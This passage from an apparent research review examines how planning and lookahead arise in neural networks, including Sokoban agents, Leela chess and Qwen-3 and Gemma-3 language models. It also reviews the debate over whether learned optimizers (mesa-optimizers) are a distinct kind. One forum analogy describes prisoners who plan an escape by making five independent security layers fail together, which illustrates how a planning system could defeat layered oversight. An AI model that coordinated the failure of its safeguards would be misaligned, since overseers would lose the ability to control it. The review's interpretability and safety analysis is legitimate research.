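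A smooth loss curve also doesn't require discrete skills. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) use two properties of text to predict how quickly loss falls with more data: how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as a model reads more of the text. Their predictions closely match measurements on two collections of text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the quantization model to motivate a formula for training on limited data.

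### Differences between runs

All of these theories describe how a skill forms in one network. Work from 2025 and 2026 adds that the same training can produce the skill at very different times, or not at all.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models with published copies from throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each size from different random starting points. Some runs of the smaller models never learned to repeat a sequence, while all ten runs did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

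They then took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy just after the jump and imposed them on the copy just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the jump came largely from a change in where the heads attended. They had picked the heads with the largest effect on the prompt they were testing, so the recovery would be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

In the addition experiments described earlier, which used hundreds of runs, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found that no run succeeded below a minimum network size. Above that size, the share of runs that succeeded rose gradually with network size. The most common result, which a researcher with one run per size would probably see, jumped at a still larger size.

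Suppose the chance that a training run produces lookahead is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive model sizes. A laboratory that trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a clean threshold, where all the models below some size lack lookahead and all the larger ones have it. This can happen even though the underlying chance rises evenly, and a repeat of the experiment might put the threshold elsewhere. The jump between Gemma-3 12B and 27B could have arisen this way.

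Chance also affects skills that larger models already have. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* took two Qwen2.5 models, reset their last attention layer and output layer to 80 different random states, and retrained each version on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Versions of the half-billion-parameter model split into a group that learned to answer in the required format and a group that never did, while all versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned it.

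### Why lookahead might come late

Hanna and Ameisen hypothesize that planning appears only in larger models because backward planning is demanding. A model must learn both to represent the planned word and to adapt the words before it. How it adapts them differs by task, so it needs separate mechanisms for choosing "an" before "accountant" and for leading up to a rhyme. A model may therefore begin to plan only after it has exhausted simpler ways of reducing its loss, and a small model may have room for one kind of planning but not another.

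Planning might improve a model's predictions only slightly at first. As a rough calculation, suppose a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has to predict the word after "Someone who handles financial records is". If every token seems equally likely, its loss is ln 100,000, or about 11.5. Learning that an article comes next, with "a" and "an" equally likely, cuts the loss to 0.69. Learning that "a" is right 77% of the time, as in Hanna and Ameisen's test, cuts it to 0.54. Planning for the noun can remove only that last 0.54, less than 5% of the original loss, and requires a more complex mechanism than either rule.

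This remains a hypothesis about the order of learning. Hanna and Ameisen's results fit it, but they would also fit a model that learns simple rules and planning at the same time and has too few parameters to plan reliably.

Planning may not always come late, since the Sokoban networks developed plan representations and most of their gain from thinking steps early in training. Simple rules may stop improving performance sooner in Sokoban because a greedy push can make a level unsolvable, while next-token training has no comparable penalty for a bad choice of article.

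### Tests on networks that plan

The theories differ in how much support they have from networks that actually look ahead.

| Prediction for lookahead | Where researchers first tested the idea | Closest evidence from planning tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A plan representation strengthens before scores improve | Modular addition and parities | Qwen-3 4B and 8B contain features for "an" that they often fail to use; Sokoban copies gain reliably from thinking steps only once probes find a good plan |
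| Onset is abrupt when a partial plan earns nothing | Parities | Networks trained on star-shaped graphs of one depth go from guessing to near-perfect answers |
| The same training gives lookahead in some runs only | Addition and text copying | The share of graph-search networks that learned the task fell as the graphs grew |
| Common uses of lookahead appear before rare ones | A mixture of parity puzzles | Qwen-3 models plan for articles at sizes where they barely plan for rhymes |
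| Lookahead appears after simpler rules run out | None, as this began as a conjecture about planning | Qwen-3 sizes are consistent with it; early plans in Sokoban are not |

The evidence in the first row is weaker than it looks, because neither result shows a plan representation growing during training while scores stay flat. The fourth row lacks a count of how often articles and rhymes occur in the training text, and the order could be due to the two tasks' difference in difficulty rather than frequency.

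Researchers could test this more directly by adapting Baherwani and colleagues' transplant. They could take the kernels that extend paths in a fully trained Sokoban network and insert them into earlier copies from the same run. If an early copy began to plan immediately, those kernels were the missing part, and their formation determined when planning began. If it improved only when researchers also inserted the kernels that start paths and choose between them, that would favour the theory that the parts are useful only together.

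## The case for a distinct kind and the case for a spectrum

Researchers disagree about whether networks that search or plan differ in kind from networks that run on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that pick a good action without working out what it leads to. If lookahead depends on several parts that work only together, networks that have all of them might form a distinct group, or they might differ from other networks only in how much lookahead they do. Much of the argument took place on two online forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, before anyone had found plan representations in chess or Sokoban networks.

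### Search as a mechanism of its own

Both sides start from the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under it, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score well on an objective that the system explicitly represents. An optimizer produced by training is called a mesa-optimizer. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* applies this term to the Sokoban network.

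The definition depends on internal structure rather than behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for anything, because its designer already searched through possible tools for the job. Similarly, a chess network might play well using only heuristics that its training program found by searching.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that search has an advantage in varied environments. Training has to find heuristics that hold up in every situation, while a network that searches only needs a good action for the situation it is in. Their toy model measures the work of finding good actions in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. The training program has *P* bits to spend on an environment with *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy (a rule for choosing actions). It can spend *f*(*x*) of those bits on producing a network that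 does *x* bits of searching for itself in each situation, and it spreads the rest over the *N* situations. The best *x* is the one that maximises

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

As *N* grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not, so it pays to let the network search.

The definition sorts systems into optimizers and non-optimizers, but the amount of search in this model comes in degrees. Whether a network would ever have just a little search depends on *f*, whose shape Hubinger and colleagues leave open. Suppose *P* is 10,000. If training can build search up gradually, using 10*x*² bits to get *x* bits of search, the best amount is *N*/20. If training instead has to use 2,000 bits at once to build a mechanism that supplies 20 bits in every situation, the mechanism is worth having only when *N* exceeds 100.

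| Situations (*N*) | Best amount of search, built bit by bit | Best amount of search, built all at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 80 | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| 120 | 6 bits | 20 bits |
| 400 | 20 bits | 20 bits |

Hubinger and colleagues lean towards the all-at-once case when they write that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be present before it improves performance. The model also understates how useful heuristics are, because it assumes that situations have nothing in common. In chess, a rule such as "don't leave the queen undefended" helps in many positions.

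They thought a network trained to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Leela does look ahead, but nobody has shown that it compares lines of play as a tree search does. They concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists.

A later defence, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a goal from a fairly wide range and returns a plan that achieves it. This definition doesn't require producing whole plans and throwing out the bad ones, which is how some people picture search and is very inefficient. For example, a route-finding program asked to get from Los Angeles to Seattle first finds routes to places in between, such as San Francisco or Sacramento. It can use the same procedure for the whole trip and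 for each part because it accepts any start and end point.

On this view, heuristics are part of search. A program searching a maze can estimate the distance to the goal by ignoring the walls and measuring a straight line, then use that estimate to help choose which openings to try first. It can do this for any goal in the maze. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise allow a network's search to use heuristics or partial models when it evaluates plans.

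The best argument for a distinct kind follows from this reuse. A single procedure that accepts many goals takes less space than a separate rule for each goal, and johnswentworth expects training to favour compact solutions. A network with such a procedure would use it to handle unfamiliar goals, break problems into parts and adapt to new layouts.

Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the post, doubted that training favours compactness in the sense of a short description. Weight decay keeps parameters small, but a network with small parameters can still need a long description. He added that engineers could shrink models like GPT-3 only about twofold before performance fell sharply, which suggests that most of the parameters were doing something. He also thought that only recurrent networks would benefit from a procedure that calls itself. Even so, the post made him substantially more inclined to expect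 search like that of A*.

Another commenter, Oliver Sourbut, found the definition too broad because it seems to include a standard formula that fits a line to data in one step. He would reserve "search" for processes that propose options and weigh them. His definition is closer to this report's, and fewer networks would meet it.

### Heuristics that become more general

Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023), in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, expect no sharp point at which models begin to search. They compare a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster probably doesn't work through a tree of moves in that time, but years of doing so have shaped the heuristics that produce the move. These heuristics can approximate the result of a full search or skip most of its steps.

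A Sokoban network might similarly learn never to push a box into a corner, and then never to push one against a wall with no target along it. Later it might learn to check that the player can still get behind the box, and finally that every other box can still reach a target. The first rule is a heuristic and the last is close to planning, but each is only a little more general than the one before.

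Hobbhahn and Peigné base their main argument on how transformers compute. A tree search repeats the same operation many times, while a transformer uses each layer once per pass, so it would need a separate copy of the operation in every layer. They think a network would use its space better by storing many compressed heuristics, some of which resemble pieces of a search. They therefore expect GPT-2 to do a little optimization, GPT-3 more and GPT-4 even more, though they allow that behaviour could still change suddenly.

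They also predicted that networks trained on mazes, chess or small packing problems would not repeat a single procedure the way a textbook algorithm does. They expected a general language model to use different internal parts for chess and for Go, even though the same tree search could handle both games.

Later results support both sides. Qwen-3 models plan for "an" at sizes where they barely plan for rhymes, which fits the view that planning is a collection of separate skills. But Saparov and colleagues' graph-search transformers repeated one operation, path merging, from layer to layer, though too unevenly to be a clean algorithm. The Sokoban network reuses its path-extending kernels at every step. This is weaker evidence against Hobbhahn and Peigné, because the network is recurrent and they said more recurrence would make them rethink their arguments.

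In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett raises a different objection to the 2019 definition. He argues that it excludes humans, whom its proponents treat as the standard example of mesa-optimizers. He suggests that people usually consider three or four options at most when deciding what to do, and that heuristics largely determine the choice by bringing those options to mind. He also doubts that anyone could extract a coherent objective from a human brain, so the brain's objective is hardly "explicit". His other example is a simple network that seems from its behavior to have the goal of collecting keys in a maze, but internally only applies a rule of following the wall until it sees a key and then heading for it.

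Other participants replied that people do sometimes search explicitly, for example when they plan how to get out of debt. One commenter imagined three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all day. Carol never plans an escape, though she would walk through an open door. Bob spends his days much as Carol does, except for one hour of planning. If the prison has five layers of security that each work 90% of the time, all five will fail for Carol only once in 100,000 attempts, because they fail independently. Alice and Bob would each arrange for all five to fail together. The commenter concluded that Bob differs from Alice in degree but from Carol in kind.

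The example separates how often a system plans from whether it can plan at all. A network could choose 96% of its moves by heuristics and still have a planning mechanism that other networks lack. But the example counts against the spectrum view only if planning is all-or-nothing, and the Sokoban rules above suggest one way that it might not be.

Several other writers find the 2019 definition too narrow or the division too sharp. *Consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers* gives the example of a thermostat, which follows a simple rule yet keeps a room at one temperature despite disturbances. It argues that there is no hard boundary between piles of simple routines and systems that reason. *Beren's Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* takes a proposed division between direct optimizers, which work out the best response on the spot, and amortised ones, which apply a function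 they learned earlier. It treats the two as ends of a spectrum, with humans as a mixture.

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski draws the division differently, between two clusters of optimization. Roughly, selection means trying candidates and keeping the best, while control means steering a single process as it unfolds, as a thermostat does. He notes that the 2019 definition covers only selection. *Searching for Search* raises the more basic difficulty that researchers don't know exactly what "search" covers, and that search algorithms may be far more varied than the usual examples.

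### Kinds with vague edges

The Sokoban rules form a series with no obvious place to draw a line, but heuristics and planning could still be different things. Philosophers call terms without sharp boundaries vague, and most vague terms still mark real differences. Day and night are different, for example, even though no single minute divides them.

Vagueness therefore doesn't show that planning is a spectrum, and clear cases at each end don't show that it is a distinct kind. Some people are clearly tall and others clearly short, but height varies continuously and tall people have little else in common. The answer depends on whether the networks that people call planners share other properties, and why.

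The philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds suits this question. A natural kind is a grouping that reflects how the world is organised and not just how people choose to sort it. Gold has a strict criterion, since every gold atom has 79 protons and no other atom does, but biological species have none. A tiger born without stripes is still a tiger, and when one species splits into two, some animals belong clearly to neither. Boyd proposed that many kinds are clusters of properties held together by some mechanism. For a species, these mechanisms include interbreeding, shared ancestry and a common environment. No property has to be present in every member, and the boundaries may be vague.

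Planners could be a kind in this sense without meeting every clause of the 2019 definition. The cluster might include representing future actions, repairing a plan that runs into an obstacle, doing better with extra computation and coping with unfamiliar layouts. The mechanism would be whatever in the network produces all of these. Barnett's objection is then much weaker, because a system with no readable objective could still belong to the kind if the same mechanism gave it enough of the other properties.

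Showing that planning networks are a distinct kind would require finding a mechanism that some networks have and others lack. A correlation among these properties would not be enough, because planning abilities would also rise together along a spectrum if every network had some of the same planning machinery and larger networks just had more of it. Similarly, larger mammals tend to have slower hearts and longer lives, but no particular weight turns a mammal into a different kind of animal. Networks that have the mechanism could still differ in lookahead depth and reliability, just as members of one species differ in size.

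### What each side expects inside two networks

Two hypothetical Sokoban networks, A and B, each solve 80% of a set of levels. A seems to rely on heuristics, and B seems to plan. Some levels have long corridors, some have junctions where the player must choose a route, and some have one box blocking another. An experimenter looks inside both networks and trains several more.

| Test | Expected if planners are a kind | Expected if planning is a matter of degree |
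| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit the activations that predict a box's route | B follows the new route and A does not | B usually follows it, and A does in some familiar layouts |
| Edit the activations that mark a target, so that it seems to be elsewhere | B builds a route to the false position, and A's rules misfire | Both adjust in part, B more often |
| Give extra thinking steps | Only B improves | Both may improve, B more |
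| Remove the parts of B that extend a route | B gets much worse on all three types of level | B gets worse on one type and keeps most of its skill on the others |
| Train more networks with similar scores | Most resemble A or B | Many fall in between |

The first three tests are less decisive than they look. Any two points on a spectrum differ, so B could outperform A on every test even if planning is a matter of degree. A might also fail to follow an edited route because the experimenter's probe missed how A represents routes.

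The experimenter learns more by removing parts of B, because this shows whether its abilities have a common source. If B's scores on the three types of level fall from 80% to 20%, 25% and 22%, the same machinery probably supports all three. If they fall to 20%, 75% and 78%, B has a separate skill for corridors. The experimenter would also have to remove other parts of the same size for comparison, since damage to any large part of a network may lower every score.

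The last row concerns the boundary between A and B. A few networks in between would still be compatible with a distinct kind that has vague edges, just as day and night are different despite dusk. If most networks fell in between, and a network with one planning ability often lacked the others, there would be little reason to group the planners as one kind.

Real networks don't fit either column exactly. Leela reuses one attention head for moves at several distances, which suggests a shared mechanism, but it seems to depend on different heads in other types of position. Qwen-3 4B has features for writing "an" but often fails to activate them. Someone who thinks planning is a distinct kind could class Qwen with the planners, as the commenter classed Bob with Alice, because it has the mechanism, even though it uses it irregularly. Someone who thinks planning is a spectrum could place Qwen between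 models that never plan for the article and models that nearly always do. To decide between these descriptions, experimenters would need to find out whether those features are part of a mechanism that also serves other kinds of planning or only help the model choose an article.

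## What sudden or gradual onset can show about kinds

Whether lookahead arises suddenly or gradually is some evidence about whether planners are a distinct kind, but it doesn't settle the question. A sudden onset would suggest a boundary between planners and other networks, and a gradual one would suggest a spectrum. Each inference has a familiar counterexample outside AI.

### Sudden changes and boiling water

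At ordinary pressure, water boils at 100 °C, and its density falls about 1,600-fold as it turns to steam. Anyone who has only heated a kettle would conclude that a sharp boundary separates liquid from gas. But liquid water can also become steam without any jump:

1. Compress the water to more than 218 times atmospheric pressure.
2. Heat it past 374 °C. Its density falls continuously and no bubbles form.
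3. Keep it hot and lower the pressure to normal. The result is ordinary steam.

Whether water jumps from liquid to vapor depends on the path its temperature and pressure take. The change is sudden if the water boils, but gradual if the path goes around the critical point, at 374 °C and 218 atmospheres, beyond which water doesn't boil.

Training can also produce the same ability in different ways. Xu and colleagues saw a jump on star-shaped graphs of one depth. If they are right that training on a mixture of depths lets a network learn short paths first and then extend them, an experimenter could produce similar planners without the jump by changing only the training examples.

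For two networks of the same design, a path without a jump always exists. Let θ_A be the parameters of a network that doesn't plan and θ_B those of one that does. As *t* goes from 0 to 1, the parameters

θ(*t*) = (1 − *t*) · θ_A + *t* · θ_B

lead from one network to the other, and the output probabilities change continuously along the way. But this holds for any two networks of one design, however different their abilities, so it can't show that planning is a spectrum. Most networks along the path would probably play badly, and training would never produce them. What matters is which networks training does produce, and whether they fall into groups.

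The best defence of inferring a distinct kind from sudden onset is that the parts of lookahead may be useful only together, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest for search. Training would then pass quickly through the intermediate stages, and few networks would finish there. Sudden onset would be a sign of a gap between planners and other networks, and the dependence between the parts would explain why planners share several properties.

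Melting is a jump that does mark a difference in kind. The molecules in ice form a repeating pattern and those in liquid water don't, so nobody has found a way to turn ice into water without a jump, the way one can turn liquid water into steam. The pattern makes ice different in kind from water, and the jump results from that difference.

Ma and Rui come close to inferring a distinct kind from sudden onset when they call the formation of a planning site at the line break "a distinct emergent phenomenon". But the jump between Gemma-3 12B and 27B is in one property, which is weak evidence for a kind because a kind requires several properties that occur together.

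### Gradual changes and the divergence of species

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestral population that lived more than six million years ago. The two lineages separated gradually, and no mother gave birth to a child of a different species. They are still distinct species, so a gradual origin doesn't rule out a distinct kind.

Gradual onset is still stronger evidence of a spectrum in networks than in animals. A clear gap separates humans from chimpanzees today partly because the populations in between died out. Intermediate networks often remain available, since developers release middle-sized models and researchers can rerun copies saved during training. Qwen-3 1.7B always writes "a", while the 14B model usually writes "an" when it should. Anyone who draws a line between them has to put the 4B and 8B models on one side or the other. This fits Hobbhahn and Peigné's view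 that search has no sharp beginning.

A smooth average can, however, conceal two discrete mechanisms. Suppose a network has one circuit that follows a rule of thumb and another that looks ahead, and each case activates only one of them. If lookahead handles a growing share of cases, average performance rises smoothly although neither circuit changes. To tell this apart from a single circuit that gradually strengthens, an experimenter could remove the plan representation in each case and measure how far the log odds of the right answer fall. In this invented example, the averages are the same under both accounts:

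| Stage of training | Average fall in log odds | If one circuit strengthens | If two circuits share the cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 0.5 | About 0.5 in every case | 2 in a quarter of cases, 0 in the rest |
| Middle | 1.0 | About 1.0 in every case | 2 in half of cases, 0 in the rest |
| Late | 1.5 | About 1.5 in every case | 2 in three quarters of cases, 0 in the rest |

The Qwen-3 results look a little like the last column, since the 4B and 8B models activate far fewer planning features when they choose the wrong article. But Hanna and Ameisen compared averages, and these would also differ if a single mechanism were weaker in the harder cases. Measuring the effect in each case would be more informative.

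Even if there are two kinds of circuit, there need not be two kinds of network, because networks could differ only in how often they rely on each circuit. Leela is a plausible example, since it has both working lookahead and a learned preference for safe play. Sandmann and colleagues place their result between studies that find algorithms inside networks and a study that finds language models doing arithmetic with collections of heuristics. On this view, "planner" describes a type of computation better than a type of network.

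### Joint or separate arrival

If planners share a cluster of properties with a common cause, those properties should tend to appear together. If planning is instead a loose collection of skills, each property should have its own onset, and some networks should keep one property without ever acquiring another. Whether several properties' curves rise at the same point is therefore better evidence about kinds than the shape of any single curve.

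Tests that differ in sensitivity can make one gradual change look like several separate onsets. Suppose a plan's influence on a language model's output grows evenly with model size, from 0 to 1. A probe can detect the plan once its influence reaches 0.2, a patch can change the planned word at 0.6, and the model adapts the preceding words at 0.9. A researcher using all three tests would report three onsets. Conversely, three unrelated mechanisms that appear at 13, 18 and 25 billion parameters would seem to appear together in a model family with only 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions.

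The table below records five properties in the most closely studied systems. "Extra computation" means additional rounds inside the network before it acts, so written reasoning and outside search programs don't count. "Disputed" means that researchers disagree or that the answer depends on a definition or threshold. "Untested" means no published experiment seems to have tested the property directly.

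| System | Plan decodable | Plan used | Alternatives evaluated | Gain from extra computation | Transfer to larger or new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leela | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Untested | Untested |
| Sokoban network | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Path-finding transformers | Untested | Untested | Disputed | Untested | Disputed |
| Qwen-3 | Yes | Yes | Untested | Untested | Disputed |
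| Gemma-3 27B | Yes | Yes | Untested | Untested | Untested |

Four of the five systems are transformers that run through their layers once per move or token, so an experimenter can't simply give them more rounds of computation. Sandmann and colleagues showed that Leela solves more of its forgotten puzzles when it runs its usual tree search, but the search program supplies the extra computation.

The entries for path-finding transformers depend on what counts as a plan. The maze studies decoded a map of the maze rather than a route through it. The sets of reachable nodes in Saparov and colleagues' networks can include nodes on wrong branches, so they aren't a plan if a plan is a chosen sequence of actions. Under a loose definition, though, building such a set for every branch might count as evaluating alternatives. The transfer entry is based on a network that could handle paths only one or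 two steps longer than those in its training.

The Qwen-3 models plan for English articles much better than for Spanish ones. Whether that counts as a failure to transfer depends on how similar we consider the two tasks.

The Sokoban network transfers, but imperfectly. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its last part so that it could run on boards of any size, then tested it on published collections of levels. It solved 221 of 486 levels that fit its original board, but only 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. Larger levels also tend to be harder in other ways, so board size explains only part of the drop.

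No entry in the table is a plain "no". This weakens the evidence, because researchers mostly chose networks they expected to plan. A table of five birds could not show that feathers and beaks go together, since every row would have both. Showing that the properties cluster also requires finding networks that lack one of them and checking whether they lack the others too.

### Evidence for a cluster

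The Sokoban network has four of the five properties, and a single mechanism could explain all four. Its path-extending kernels build the route, which probes can decode and edits can redirect. The kernels lengthen the route with each extra round, and they can work on larger boards because they operate on every square. The cluster view requires a common cause of this kind.

Bush and colleagues also ran their network on levels unlike those in its training. Some had five or six boxes instead of four, and others had no player to carry out a plan. In both, the probes showed routes connecting boxes to targets. When the experimenters added a wall across a planned route after the level had begun, the network replaced it with another. These are examples, not success rates, but they suggest a general procedure that works on whatever boxes and targets are present.

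Evidence on timing comes from copies of the network that the same researchers saved during training. Besides the correlation between probe scores and extra levels solved, they report that thinking steps began to help around the time the network became able to use them to improve its plan. They take this as a sign that the network uses its plan representation to plan. However, they tested the saved copies for only two of the four properties, decodability and the gain from extra computation, so nobody knows when the other two appeared.

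A comparison between two sizes of Sokoban network is harder to interpret. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a smaller version, with one layer applied once per move, makes less accurate plans that do not reach as far ahead. Its early circling also seems less deliberate, since forced thinking steps removed about 60% of its circles, compared with about 75% for the larger network. All these properties are weaker in the smaller network, as one would expect if both networks share a mechanism that is stronger in the larger one. But we would see the same pattern if the networks were two points on a spectrum.

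Even the Sokoban network may not plan with a single mechanism. Bush and colleagues repeated their steering experiment, marking only the start of the long route and not marking the short one as unused. The success rate fell much more for the player's path than for the box's route. They suggest that the network plans the two differently, choosing the player's path mostly by avoiding certain squares. In some levels, the network also failed to switch to a shorter route when the experimenters removed a wall, perhaps because it stops revising a route once it is complete.

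The ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on Sokoban has a decodable plan but cannot gain from thinking steps. Its plan does not improve during a level, but it does improve from the early layers to the middle ones, which suggests that successive layers do some of the computation that the recurrent network spreads over successive rounds. A defender of the cluster view could therefore treat the ResNet as a planner whose design prevents it from having one of the usual properties, just as a flightless bird is still a bird. That is reasonable, but it means that the extra-computation column partly reflects how engineers built a network rather than what the network learned.

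### Evidence for separate parts

Forward and backward planning are more separate in the language models. In couplets, Qwen-3 models show forward planning but no clear backward planning. The article task gave a similar result. When Hanna and Ameisen steered models with the features for a planned noun such as "accountant", the models often wrote the noun but seldom the article that should precede it. A representation of a future word can evidently make a model write that word without making the model prepare for it.

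These features also don't seem to belong to a special planning mechanism. The feature for "accountant" appears to represent the word in general, even in texts where the model isn't planning to write it. Hanna and Ameisen describe the resulting abilities as "piecemeal", because the mechanism for articles differs from the one for rhymes. They do find that in the successful cases, features for the planned word activate other features that adapt what comes before it. This common pattern could support a broader kind, defined by how the parts are arranged. But it would be a looser grouping than the Sokoban one, where the same kernels do all the planning, because finding one such mechanism in a model would not show whether the model has others.

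A model can store information about a rhyme at the line break without using it there. Ma and Rui call storage and use "dissociable" because, of the models they tested, only Gemma-3 27B uses the rhyme information that probes find at the line break. Steering vectors gave the same result as patching. In layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3 27B, steering at the line break produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time, while in Qwen-3 32B and Llama-3 70B it had almost no effect. The finding therefore holds for both methods of intervention, but only at the line break, because Qwen-3 32B and Llama-3 70B use the rhyme information at the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui also caution that even in Gemma-3 27B, the representation at the line break might matter only when an experimenter inserts it.

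Leela has one part that chooses moves and another that predicts the result of the game. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the second part gave better winning chances to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move Leela preferred. This shows that a network can predict outcomes well and still not choose moves accordingly. It isn't evidence that Leela compares both moves in a single pass, because Leela had to process each resulting position as a new input.

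### Borderline and immature cases

Someone who thinks planners are a kind could reply that these separations come from immature cases, just as a tadpole's lack of legs doesn't show that frogs are a loose collection of separate features. On this view, Qwen-3 4B and 8B have an incomplete mechanism that matures as models get larger, and forward planning comes first because backward planning builds on it.

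Some of the evidence fits. Planning for "an" becomes reliable at 14B, and larger models more often lead up to a planned word in stories. Two of the separations are harder to explain this way:

- Qwen-3 32B and Llama-3 70B are larger than Gemma-3 27B, yet they don't depend on the line break. They seem to have a different way of rhyming, and nothing suggests that they are on the way to Gemma's.
- Leela's forgotten puzzles come from a strong, fully trained network. Its preference for safe moves helps in most positions, so more training of the same kind might not remove it.

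The reply also risks becoming impossible to refute if every network with only some of the properties counts as immature. To avoid this, its defenders would have to define a mature case in advance. They could predict, for example, that any Qwen model that rhymes correctly more than 90% of the time will also adapt the words before the rhyme. If Qwen models rhymed that well for years of releases without adapting those words, that would count against the reply.

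In borderline cases, counting finished rhymes would make a weak plan look unused. Experimenters could instead measure how far each intervention shifts the log odds and plot that shift against the probe score for many models. If a single mechanism strengthens with model size, the points should lie close to one curve. If decodability and use are separate, models with the same probe score should differ widely in how far the intervention shifts the log odds.

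### Few networks and few runs

The table has too few systems to decide between the two readings. It covers two copies of one Sokoban design and mostly one Leela network, and the evidence on the line break comes from one model, Gemma-3 27B. The most complete row also comes from a game whose grid matches the layout of the network's activations. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a second game, Mini PacMan, but say it is still an open question whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

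Definitions of planning also differ. Qwen-3 14B's couplets involve a plan by Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, but they don't meet Hanna and Ameisen's condition of backward planning. So a researcher could find a cluster or separate parts in the same results, depending on which properties the definition already includes.

Most of the results also come from single training runs, in which two properties might arrive together by coincidence. Several runs would make a better test. Suppose an experimenter trains the Sokoban network five times and finds these onsets, in millions of moves:

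| Run | Probe first finds a plan | Thinking steps first help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 21 | 22 |
| 3 | 13 | 14 |
| 4 | 35 | 37 |
| 5 | 17 | 18 |

The two onsets vary greatly between runs but stay within two million moves of each other, so they probably have a common cause. If thinking steps had first helped at about 20 million moves in every run, regardless of when the plan appeared, the two properties would look separate. The experimenter should also track a skill that needs no lookahead, such as not pushing boxes into corners. If its onset also varied with the other two, the common cause might just be how quickly each network learned the game.
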